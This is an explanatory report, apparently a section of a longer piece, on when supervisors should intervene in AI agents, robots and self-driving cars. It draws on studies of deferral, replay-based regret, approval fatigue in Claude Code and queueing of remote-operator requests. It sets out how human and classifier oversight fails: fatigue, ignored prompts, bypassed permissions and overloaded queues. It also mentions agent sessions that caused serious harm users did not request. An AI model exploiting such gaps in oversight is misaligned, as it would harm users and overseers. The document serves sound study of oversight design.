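The idea has a precedent in machine learning research on single decisions. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, studied classifiers that either answer or pass the case to an expert. They counted the classifier's errors on the cases it answers and the expert's errors on the rest, and proved that the total is lowest if the classifier defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best answer.

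When help carries no penalty, this comparison is the same as the one for intervention value, because the expert's chance of being right exceeds the classifier's by *pr* − (1 − *p*)*h*. If deferring carries a fixed penalty that is the same for every expert, the problem is the one Chow solved.

Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together by giving a neural network one extra output, "defer". For each training example, the loss is

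−log *q*(correct answer) − [expert was right] × log *q*(defer)

where *q* is the probability the network gives to an output, and the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. The network therefore learns to defer only on the kinds of case that the expert handles well. A variant puts less weight on those cases, so that a small network can concentrate on the ones the expert gets wrong.

In one experiment, a simulated expert labelled small photographs with 95.2% accuracy, the same as an average human annotator. The jointly trained system reached 96.3%. A system that trained separate models of the classifier's and the expert's accuracy, then compared their confidence, reached 95.1%, no better than asking the expert every time. But the jointly trained system deferred to the expert on 48% of images, compared with 21% for the separately trained system, so some of its advantage may come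 from asking more often. Papers cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extend the approach to missing expert labels, limits on workload and experts who vary.

The method needs examples of the expert's answers. These are easy to collect for photographs, because a person's label does not depend on whether the machine asked for it. But for an agent halfway through a task, a log records only what happened after the choice the supervisor made.

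### Replaying an agent from the same state

Zhang and colleagues obtained the missing outcomes by returning an agent to the same state and trying each alternative. Their main tests used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and two small language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The method has four steps:

1. The agent attempts a task, and the researchers choose points in the run at which a supervisor might act.
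2. They replay the agent to each point and keep the replay only if every step matches the original run.
3. From that state, they run three alternatives: the agent continues, an expert planner takes over, or the task stops.
4. They score each result. Success earns 1 and failure −1, minus 0.01 per step and 0.05 for a handover. Stopping earns 0.

The regret of a supervisor's choice is the difference between its score and the best of the three. Zhang and colleagues then trained several supervisors with the same 26 features of the run so far, the same type of prediction model and the same procedure for setting two thresholds. Only the quantity that the model learned to predict changed. (The last supervisor in the table needed a different decision rule, because it predicts two quantities.)

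| What the supervisor learned to predict | Average regret, main test | Average regret, points throughout the task |
|---|---|---|
| Whether continuing fails | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Score from continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether a handover succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Score from a handover minus score from continuing | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Score from a handover | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Both scores separately | 0.069 | 0.095 |

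Changing the label from failure to the score after a handover cut regret by 0.419 (95% interval 0.340 to 0.501). The intervention value, which is the difference between the scores from handing over and continuing, did slightly worse than the handover score. The difference doesn't show whether both scores are below zero, in which case stopping is best.

The failure score did badly because it gave similar scores to tasks that needed opposite treatment. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handover was the best action in 46% and stopping in 48%. Both kinds were scattered along the whole range of scores, so recalibration could not separate them. The failure score's regret was 0.275 even with thresholds chosen using the test results. A single score trained on intervention outcomes had a regret of 0.229 without that advantage.

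The size of the gain depends on how the researchers valued stopping. If neither the agent nor the expert can finish a task, a handover scores about 0.05 less than continuing but more than 1 less than stopping. Much of the regret therefore comes from failing to stop such tasks. An operator who considers an abandoned task as bad as a failed one would gain less from the new label.

### Fewer handovers and more successes

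Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the advantage would hold when the supervisor's own decisions shaped the run. They replaced the expert planner with GPT-5.4, a much stronger language model than the agents, and used 300 new household tasks. The supervisors had learned from replays with the same fallback and were not updated during the test. The better supervisor predicted the result of each action directly from the features of the run.

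| Supervisor | Tasks handed over | Succeeded | Failed | Stopped | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hands over | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.391 |
| Uses failure risk | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% | −0.146 |
| Uses intervention outcomes | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 0.020 |

The supervisor trained on intervention outcomes handed over fewer tasks and completed more. Its average score was higher in all six runs of 50 tasks. The gain in success rate is less certain. Treating the results as independent samples of 300 gives a 95% interval of about 0 to 16 percentage points for the gain, but the true uncertainty is probably smaller because both supervisors were tested on the same tasks.

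Stopping every task at the first decision would have scored −0.010, only 0.030 less than the best supervisor. Zhang and colleagues did not separate the benefit of choosing better handovers from the benefit of stopping at better moments.

Gains were much smaller on two reasoning tests, where the fallback was the same small model trying again with a calculator or a search tool. Regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394 on school mathematics problems. On questions that combine facts from several articles, it fell from 0.436 to 0.417, which was within the margin of error. A better supervisor can add little if the fallback rarely helps. When the researchers substituted a fallback that always gave the right answer, the gain rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on mathematics, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on the multi-article questions. With a perfect fallback, failure risk is enough to choose the best action, so these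 gains came from predicting that risk better.

A weak fallback can also make the simpler labels misleading. When the household expert acted for only two steps and then ended the task, a supervisor trained on the handover score had a regret of 0.316, compared with 0.232 for one trained on failure. Predicting both scores separately reduced regret to 0.106. These figures come from only six small runs, but they suggest that predicting the outcome of each action works better than relying on one number.

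Running both alternatives took about twice as long as running only the continuation. In a further test with four possible actions, the researchers ran only a quarter of the extra alternatives, chosen where the model was least certain, and kept 92% of the gain, compared with 79% when they chose the quarter at random.

### Interventions that spoil good runs

Vasudev and colleagues showed that an accurate supervisor can lower an agent's success rate if the agent responds poorly to interruption. Their supervisor predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted a failure, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering test, these interventions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38%. A second agent was at best unaffected, and a third lost at least two points. The researchers tried six thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9 with the third agent, and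 it did worse at every one than it did without a supervisor.

Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer. Undoing that answer led it to abandon a correct approach and start unnecessary searches, which triggered more interventions. Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening before the third step. They also recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the supervisor, to check that

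*p* > *d*/(*R* + *d*)

where *R* and *d* are their recovery and disruption rates. On household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time, with *R* at 12% and *d* at 56%. The formula requires a failure rate above 82%, so it predicted a small gain, and success in the full test rose from 5.8% to as much as 8.6%.

A pilot that small gives only a rough estimate. The household percentages match three repetitions of 50 tasks with 16 successes, 9 of which the supervisor disrupted. With those counts, the 95% interval for *d* is about 33% to 77%. In the worked example, where 90% of tasks succeed, a pilot of 50 tasks would contain about five failures, far too few to estimate a rescue rate.

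Robots have the same problem, although a cautious supervisor can limit it. *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboHarness-Zero, in which a model that interprets images and text supervises a robot's control policy. At regular checkpoints, the supervisor uses camera images to check whether the robot is making progress. If the robot has stalled or is reaching for the wrong object, the supervisor first rewords the instruction. After two failed physical attempts, the supervisor can briefly move the arm itself and then return control.

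In 200 simulated kitchen scenes, the robot succeeded in 115 alone and 141 with GPT-6 Astra as supervisor. With supervision, it succeeded again in 104 of the 115 scenes and completed 37 of the 85 it had failed alone. The supervisor intervened in all 11 scenes that turned from success to failure, and took over the arm in nine. In three of them, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover software then kept the gripper closed, which prevented another attempt.

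The supervisor intervened in 23 of the scenes that the robot could solve alone, and 11 of those (48%) failed. Shen and colleagues also ran a control that only repeated the original instruction at intervals, and it failed in the same 11 scenes, so the 48% figure probably overstates the harm caused by intervening. The robot probably solves those 11 scenes only some of the time, and the supervisor tends to step in when a run is already going badly.

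Chance can also exaggerate rescues, as it did in the reruns of CURA's failed tasks. In the control, which repeated the instruction without a supervisor, 17 of the 85 failed scenes succeeded. A fairer estimate uses only the scenes that had the same result when the robot worked alone and in the control. The supervised robot succeeded in all 96 scenes that had succeeded twice and in 22 of the 68 that had failed twice. That is a rescue rate of 32%, compared with 44% in the simple comparison.

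The more often a robot succeeds on its own, the smaller the share of those successes that supervision can spoil and still improve the outcome. If supervision rescues 44% of failures, a robot that succeeds 57.5% of the time benefits if it keeps more than 68% of its successes. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time would have to keep about 98%.

### Limiting the number of spoiled tasks

*SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) chooses its threshold subject to a limit on spoiled tasks. The acting system is a language model that reasons at length before answering. About every 256 tokens, a fast second model estimates the probability that a described problem has appeared, such as the reasoner detecting that a question lacks necessary information but still trying to answer it. SOMA adds up this evidence over successive checks. It first inserts a reminder, which the reasoner can ignore, and takes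 over only if enough new evidence builds up afterwards. The reasoner cannot reverse a takeover, which ends the reasoning and steers the model to an answer or a refusal.

To set the takeover threshold *t*, Qian and colleagues run the reasoner on calibration questions with and without SOMA. They count *L*(*t*), the number of questions that it handles correctly alone but wrongly with SOMA, and choose the lowest threshold for which

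*L*(*t*) ≤ (lowest *L* at any threshold) + δ

The operator sets δ, the number of extra spoiled tasks they will accept in exchange for earlier takeovers. Qian and colleagues set it to 0 and used 200 calibration questions for each kind of problem.

One reasoner's rate of correctly refusing questions with no valid answer rose from 70.5% to 87.2%, but its rate of wrongly refusing answerable questions also rose, from 2.4% to 8.0%. The rule keeps harm close to the lowest level SOMA can achieve on the calibration questions, though that level may not be zero. The rule also doesn't account for how many wrong answers each threshold corrects, so it suits an operator who considers a spoiled task much worse than a missed rescue. Because the reasoner's output is partly random and the researchers ran each question only once, some questions counted as spoiled may have changed by chance.

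Starting with a reminder did not always help. On unanswerable questions, reminders alone left the refusal rate almost unchanged, and takeovers without reminders worked about as well as the full system. When the problem was needless rechecking of a finished answer, the full system cut one reasoner's token use by 42%. Takeovers without reminders cut it by only 22% but gave slightly higher accuracy.

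### Interventions that come too late

A correct alarm achieves nothing if the fallback can no longer save the task. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis et al., 2026) measured when simulated robot arms reach that point. The researchers saved the complete state of the simulator and the robot's controller every 8 or 10 steps, then restarted from each saved state several times. After each restart, the robot either continued or first ran a fixed recovery script, in which it paused, released any object it was gripping and pulled back. The researchers called a state recoverable if, by a cautious estimate, either option had at least a 50% chance of success in the time left.

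One robot failed 66 of 481 tasks. Only 14 of those failures contained a saved state from which continuing would have met the 50% standard. Counting states from which the recovery script would have met it raised the number to 34. In the other 32 failures, neither continuing nor running the script met the standard from any saved state, so even a perfect and immediate alarm would probably not have helped.

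The chance to recover also ended early. For failures that were recoverable at some point, the last recoverable state came at a median of step 44 of 220 if the robot continued and step 64 if it could use the script. When the robot dropped an object, continuing had stopped being a good option a median of 34 steps earlier. A supervisor that monitored for lack of progress caught 88% of failures, but its alarms came at step 133 on average.

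A fallback that still works late in the task would help without the extra false alarms of a lower threshold, but it has to suit the robot. In two tests with deliberately weakened versions of the same robot, the recovery script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 in one and from 51 to 41 in the other.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated whether it paid to stop a robot after an alarm and start again. They assumed that a reset costs ten times as much as a typical successful attempt. Stopping a failing attempt at step 133 saves the remaining 87 steps, worth 0.09 resets. A false alarm costs about 1.24 resets, because it throws away a good attempt. With 13.7% of attempts failing, the costs and savings balance when the false-alarm rate *f* satisfies

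0.137 × 0.88 × 0.09 = 0.863 × *f* × 1.24

which gives 1.0%. The supervisor's actual rate was 7.25%, although the researchers had chosen its threshold to give 5%. Even a supervisor that recognised every failure at the first step could afford a rate of only about 3%.

None of the supervisors tested clearly beat never intervening on the two full-strength robots, although their results on standard measures of detection and timing were favourable in 61 of 75 comparisons. One supervisor did beat never intervening in three of six tests on weakened robots, which failed more often. All the failures were harmless timeouts, so the only benefit of stopping early was saving time. If a failure could damage the robot or its surroundings, stopping it would be more valuable, and more false alarms would be acceptable.

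### When states cannot be replayed

An operator cannot rewind a customer's account or a moving car to compare outcomes with and without an intervention, but can test whether interventions help by making them at random. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents that handle simulated customer-service requests. Each time an agent proposed an action, such as cancelling an order, a coin flip determined whether the action was reviewed or executed immediately. Because the choice was random, the difference in final success between reviewed and unreviewed cancellations estimates how much reviewing them helps. Reviews improved success for several types of order-handling action. In a second set of tasks, their effect varied with the agent and the skill involved.

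That estimate assumes that later actions also have a 50% chance of review. A later review may catch the same mistake, which makes the earlier one look less useful than it would be alone. The effect of one review with none afterwards is harder to measure because few runs follow that pattern. If nine more decisions remain, only one run in 512 has no further review. Sawarni and colleagues therefore use a statistical model of how the effects depend on the situation, which adds assumptions that may be wrong even though reviews are assigned by coin flip.

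A live system can randomise much less. In the worked example with the threshold at 1, an operator could let a random 10% of alarms pass without an intervention. Over 10,000 tasks, that would leave 227 tasks alone and interrupt 2,043. About 63% of the tasks left alone would succeed, compared with 95% of the interrupted ones. The difference of 32 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 6 points, and about 73 fewer tasks would succeed because of the experiment. It would not estimate *r* and *h* separately, but the operator needs only their combined effect, *pr* − (1 − *p*)*h*.

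That average is a poor guide to where to put the threshold. For tasks with a score of exactly 1, an intervention raises the chance of success by only 7 points. An operator considering moving the threshold should therefore randomise interventions among tasks with scores close to it. Below the threshold, the experiment adds interventions instead of withholding them, which is usually safer. Where a single failure could injure someone, an operator should not withhold any interventions.

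Simulation avoids that danger if it reproduces the real task closely enough. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replayed 3,000 saved states and confirmed that the robot's joints moved exactly as before. A separate check found that the restarted robots received the wrong camera noise in some tests, and the researchers had to rerun those tests. Such checks only compare a replay with the simulator, so they cannot show that the simulator matches a real robot, which may face damage, delays and different contact forces.

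An easier option is to estimate the rescue rate separately for each type of failure. Shen and colleagues classified the robot's 85 failures before looking at which ones the supervisor had rescued.

| Type of failure when the robot worked alone | Rescued |
|---|---|
| Chose the wrong target | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Lost track of the order or progress of steps | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Failed at a movement in a task it sometimes completes | 22 of 40 (55%) |
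| Failed at a movement in a task it had never completed | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Unclear | 2 of 6 (33%) |

The pattern is plausible, since handing control back does little good if the robot lacks the necessary skill. But the 95% interval for the 20% figure runs from 6% to 51%, so the table is only a starting point for setting *r*. A supervisor also has to recognise the type of failure while the task is still running. The harm rate must be estimated separately, from tasks that were going well, and a small rate takes a lot of data to estimate. Measuring a harm rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 false alarms, or roughly 5,300 tasks in the worked example.

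For programming agents, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) argues that the cause of a failure determines whether stopping, switching models or retrying can help. A retry may fix an unlucky run but probably won't help if the agent cannot solve the problem. The paper recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts. Otherwise, a supervisor that orders a retry gets credit for the benefit of an extra attempt. On the question-answering test, Vasudev and colleagues calculated that interrupting only runs that would fail could raise one agent's success from 57% to 65%. Letting the agent finish twice and always picking the better result would raise it to 68%.

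## Matching interventions to the people who must handle them

The worked example keeps the rescue rate at 0.9 and the harm rate at 0.02 however often the supervisor intervenes. That is reasonable if the fallback is software. But a person who answers 500 requests a day will probably give each one less thought than a person who answers 50, and requests that arrive faster than people can handle them have to wait. Lowering the threshold sends people more requests, so it can make the fallback less effective.

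Suppose the rescue rate starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.05 for every additional 100 interventions per 1,000 tasks, while the harm rate stays at 0.02.

| Threshold | Interventions per 1,000 tasks | Rescue rate | Successes with a falling rescue rate | Successes with a fixed rescue rate of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 0.91 | 945 | 945 |
| 1 | 227 | 0.84 | 968 | 973 |
| 0 | 548 | 0.68 | 957 | 979 |
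| Always intervene | 1,000 | 0.45 | 927 | 972 |

Successes peak at 477 interventions with a fixed rescue rate, but at about 265 with the falling rate. Beyond that point, more interventions reduce successes even if they cost nothing, although the total stays above the 900 the acting system achieves alone.

The peak comes earlier because each extra request makes the person slightly worse at handling all the others. At a threshold of 1, one more intervention adds about 0.066 successes by itself, but it also loses about 0.042 successes by lowering the rescue rate for the 84 failing tasks that the supervisor already catches. An extra success therefore takes about 42 interventions, compared with 14 when the rescue rate is fixed.

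The 5-point decline is an assumption. Real fallbacks may decline faster, more slowly or not at all over the range an operator cares about. The available studies mostly cover people who get very many requests or almost none.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every command or file change, which is about as cautious as a supervisor can be. People who face that many requests tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue."

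To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did not run anything dangerous. Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier that now replaces most of these prompts blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

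The classifier also blocked all but 6 of the commands that testers stopped, plus 800 that testers approved. Asking a person to approve everything the classifier allowed would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on.

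These rates may not apply to developers at work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It reported no false-alarm rates for this comparison, and catch rates alone cannot show who judged better, because a tester who rejected every prompt would have stopped every dangerous command. In a separate test, the classifier's false-alarm rate on ordinary commands was 0.4%, which suggests that it did not gain its advantage by blocking a great deal, but there is no matching figure for the testers.

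In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, and points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The approval rate alone is weak evidence, because if 1% of commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users may also reject plans more often because a plan gives them far more to disagree with than a single command does.

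Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 62% of users had either switched to a mode that skips permission prompts or told the software not to ask again about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. Because the supervisor asked about everything, many people turned off some or all of its prompts, much as F-16 pilots had switched off their early ground warnings.

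Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier, a language model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. These figures give no sign that frequent approval made people safer, but they do not isolate the classifier's effect, because users chose their own mode and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

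A supervisor that passes on only the commands it flags changes what the person sees. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A person who reviews every command sees 999 harmless ones for each dangerous one. Now suppose a supervisor flags 89% of dangerous commands and 0.4% of harmless ones. The person would see about five of every 1,000 commands, and 18% of those they saw would be dangerous. They would have to miss very few of these dangerous commands to make up for the 11% that the supervisor let through, but they could spend 200 times as long on each command they reviewed.

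### From approving actions to watching the agent

People can also supervise by watching an agent work and interrupting when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users of Claude Code shift towards this as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

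Anthropic suggests that experienced users still supervise but have changed how they do it. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent proceed and step in when they see a need.

Other explanations are possible, some of which Anthropic raises. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which require more input whoever is supervising. The product required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the change may be users discovering a setting they preferred. The people who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, and they may have worked this way from the beginning.

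Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% occurred because the user had already received enough help. The study did not measure how many failures users noticed or missed, so a 9% interruption rate does not show that watching an agent works better than approving its actions.

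Watching is also harder when the agent works for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. Few people will follow every step for that long. The agent can reduce the burden by asking when it is unsure. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, though Anthropic cautions that it may not have stopped at the right moments.

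### False alarms, trust and switching off

Human-factors researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on when no alarm sounds. False alarms give people a reason to comply less, and misses give them a reason to rely less. Lowering the alarm threshold can therefore make a person less likely to act on each alarm, because it produces more false alarms.

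In interviews reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, drivers of partially automated Teslas described this effect. They reported sudden hard braking on empty roads, and were more likely to switch the automation off afterwards. After one car braked from 80 to about 40 miles per hour on a clear motorway, its driver did not use the system for about a month. Others complained that the car warned them to hold the steering wheel when their hands were already on it. Interviews can show that people react this way, but not how many false alarms it takes or whether the same people later ignore correct alarms.

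A person who trusts a system too much is a poor fallback. *Do you trust me?* cites earlier studies in which drivers with more trust in the automation took longer to take over or did nothing at all, and another in which drivers with less trust were more likely to take over during a critical manoeuvre. Because trust affects how often and how quickly people step in, a rescue rate measured with new users may not apply after they have had months of good or bad experience with the system.

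### When failures are rare

Some systems give a person nothing to do for long periods and then require help within seconds. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 106 drivers on a track. A test car steered itself and kept its distance from a car in front, while the driver had to watch and intervene if necessary. After the test car had driven almost faultlessly for 30 minutes, the car in front swerved out of the lane to reveal a stationary dummy car or a rubbish bag.

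In the experiments where the test car would not avoid the object on its own, 21 of 76 drivers (28%, 95% interval about 19% to 39%) hit the object while looking at it. The researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, sometimes in a training session, and reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

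All the drivers worked for Volvo, though not on automation. Because they all used the automated system, the study cannot show how many would have crashed when driving normally. It does show that measuring where people look is not enough to establish that they are ready to intervene.

A clear request may help much more than a general duty to watch. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes two track experiments. In one, drivers supervised an assisted car that gave no warning of the hazard, and a third of them crashed, whether or not they had to keep their hands on the wheel. In the other, the car did all the driving, then asked the driver to take over shortly before the hazard came into view. Every driver took over, none crashed, and they drove about as well as when they drove manually throughout.

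The two results come from separate experiments that used different kinds of automation and told drivers different things about their responsibilities, so they are not a controlled comparison. Some of the crashes in the first experiment also appear to involve the same drivers that Victor and colleagues studied. The request came before the driver could see the hazard, so the extra time may have mattered as much as the alarm. The result still suggests that a person can respond well to a rare request if it is explicit and early enough. Uber's safety driver got no such request, since the car sounded no alert until 0.2 seconds before the crash.

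Philip Koopman, who studies driverless car safety as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that safety drivers become less dependable as a test car fails less often. A driver who sees a mistake every few minutes expects the next one and stays alert. If the car makes one only every few weeks, the driver's attention drifts, but mistakes are still too frequent to go unhandled. Koopman calls this range a valley of degraded supervision. A car that almost never fails can be safe even with an inattentive driver, so the danger may be greatest at intermediate failure rates.

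The argument depends on how two rates change: how often the car makes a dangerous mistake, and what share of those mistakes the driver handles. If the car makes one every 10 hours and the driver handles 99% of them, one goes unhandled every 1,000 hours. If the car improves to one mistake every 100 hours but the driver now handles only 85%, one goes unhandled about every 670 hours, so the improved car is more dangerous. If the car improves to one mistake every 10,000 hours, one goes unhandled every 20,000 hours even if the driver handles only half.

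A tenfold improvement in the car makes testing safer only if the driver's miss rate rises less than tenfold. Koopman's curves are hypothetical, so they can't be used to tell how deep the valley is for a particular car. He concludes that a company should tighten its checks on safety drivers as an immature car improves, and relax them only once the car is nearly as safe as a human driver on its own.

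### Why both frequent and rare requests can fail

In both approval fatigue and failing vigilance, the person seldom meets a situation that requires a different response, although the two problems seem to call for opposite remedies because the first comes with many requests and the second with few. A tester who has approved 50 harmless commands has learned that approving is right, much as a driver who has watched a car steer itself for 30 minutes has learned that doing nothing is right.

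On this view, the number of requests matters less than the share that need action. In the worked example, 71% of interventions are for failing tasks when the threshold is 2, 37% when it is 1, and 18% when it is 0. Lowering the threshold to keep an operator alert would mostly give them practice at dismissing false alarms, and would take up time they need for the requests that do need action.

Raising the threshold has its own risk if the operator must also notice failures that cause no alarm, because it leaves them with long quiet periods and more misses to find. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reviews evidence that people do not stay vigilant for long when they supervise automation, and that their minds wander when the task is monotonous. An operator who only answers explicit requests can do other work in between, as participants in Hoque and colleagues' study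 did by playing a memory game while supervising robots. The job's designer should therefore decide whether the operator will monitor for failures or respond to requests, and not count on them to do both.

This explanation fits the studies, but none of them tested it directly. A direct test would have to vary the number of requests independently of the share that need action. Pipkorn's drivers each answered a request after a short period of automation, so their responses are weak evidence of how someone would respond in their fifth month of answering requests.

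A company can measure its own operators as Anthropic's contractor measured the testers, by occasionally inserting a request with a known right answer. To detect a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%, it would need about 200 of these under each condition. It should also insert harmless requests that look suspicious, because otherwise an operator who rejects everything will get a perfect score. The inserted requests must be rare enough that they do not keep people more alert than ordinary work would.

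### How waiting times grow

Even a perfectly attentive person can handle only so many requests. Suppose one operator can deal with 20 an hour, or one every three minutes on average, and that requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a request's arrival to its resolution is

*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*)

where *μ* is the number of requests the operator can handle in an hour and *λ* is the number that arrive.

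| Requests per hour | Share of time the operator is busy | Average time to resolution | Requests that take more than 30 minutes | Total delay added by one more request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 0.7% | 12 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes | 14% | 75 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 61% | 20 hours |

Going from 16 to 19 requests an hour adds 19% to the work and quadruples the time to resolution. At 20 or more, the backlog grows without limit. Delays build up even when the operator has spare time on average, because the operator cannot use idle time at ten o'clock to handle five requests that arrive together at eleven.

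The last column adds the new request's own time to the delay it causes for others. This total matters because the cost rule treats the cost of an intervention, *c*, as fixed. One more request always takes three minutes of work, but it adds 12 minutes of total delay at 10 requests an hour and 20 hours at 19 requests an hour, spread across everyone waiting behind it. A manager who counts only the operator's wages will therefore set the threshold far too low when the operator is nearly always busy.

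The effect can reverse the benefit of a more cautious threshold. Suppose the acting system in the worked example performs 70 tasks an hour and one operator handles the interventions. With the threshold at 1, about 16 requests arrive each hour and take an average of 15 minutes to resolve. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 raises the number of requests to between 18 and 19 an hour and the average resolution time to 42 minutes.

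If tasks could wait indefinitely, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.85 would raise successes from 973 to 975 per 1,000. But suppose the operator can save a failing task only by resolving the request within 30 minutes. The same change would then reduce the share of requests resolved in time from 87% to 51%, and successes from 963 to 937. Even a threshold of 2 would do better than 0.85, with 945 successes, although the supervisor would catch only half the failing tasks.

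A second operator would solve most of this problem. With two people sharing one queue and the threshold at 0.85, the average time to resolution drops from 42 minutes to about 4. When two operators each receive 16 requests an hour, combining their separate queues cuts the average from 15 minutes to just over 8, because neither is idle while a request waits for the other.

These calculations assume that requests arrive independently of one another. That is a poor assumption when one event affects many machines at once.

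### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car would occasionally ask a remote worker to confirm its choice before going ahead.

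Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. They sent so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped at dark lights with their hazard lights flashing, and that others stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing traffic around them. Waymo suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups.

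Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that they worked well in smaller power failures. They became a problem at a larger scale because one cause could then trigger requests from many cars. A short pause at a junction is nearly harmless, but a car that waits several minutes for a response blocks other traffic, so the harm rate rose as the queue of requests grew.

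The blocked traffic included other Waymo cars. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a technology law centre at Stanford University, clearing such a jam can require moving some cars before others. Remote workers who handle each car as a separate case may not be able to do that quickly, because the first car in their queue may be blocked by a car that comes later in the queue.

A backlog can also last much longer than the surge that caused it. If an operator who can handle 20 requests an hour receives 40 an hour for two hours, 40 requests are waiting at the end. When arrivals return to their normal rate of 10 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 10 an hour and takes four more hours to clear. Waymo did not publish the number of requests, the number of remote workers or the waiting times, so nobody outside the company can tell how far demand exceeded capacity.

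Waymo's main technical remedy was to send fewer requests. It began giving its cars information about local power failures so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should help with the next blackout, but another kind of event could cause a new surge of requests. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that regulators should now require some proof that driverless taxis would cope with an earthquake.

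No company could afford to employ enough people for the worst case. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate by Goodall that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States, if each car needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. In the emergency the paper considers, 147,000 cars need help at once. Even if all the operators were on duty, each would face nearly eight requests, and the last cars would wait for more than half an hour. How a car behaves while it waits therefore matters as much as the number of operators. A car that can reach the side of the road by itself is much safer to leave waiting than one that stops in a junction.

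### How many operators a fleet needs

Some interventions cannot wait for an operator to become free. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, calculated how many remote operators a fleet would need to supervise driverless cars as they join a motorway. An operator takes control when both the joining car and a car already on the motorway could reach the merging point within a few seconds at full acceleration. If every operator is busy, the car has to merge without supervision.

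The share of cars that find nobody free is

*P* = (*aᵏ*/*k*!) / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *aᵏ*/*k*!)

where *k* is the number of operators and *a* is the average number that would be busy if there were always enough. If *a* is 10, a team of 10 operators leaves 21% of cars unsupervised. It takes 18 to bring this below 1% and 29 to bring it below one in a million. A fleet manager who hires for the average demand therefore fails about one request in five, and very high reliability takes nearly three times the average.

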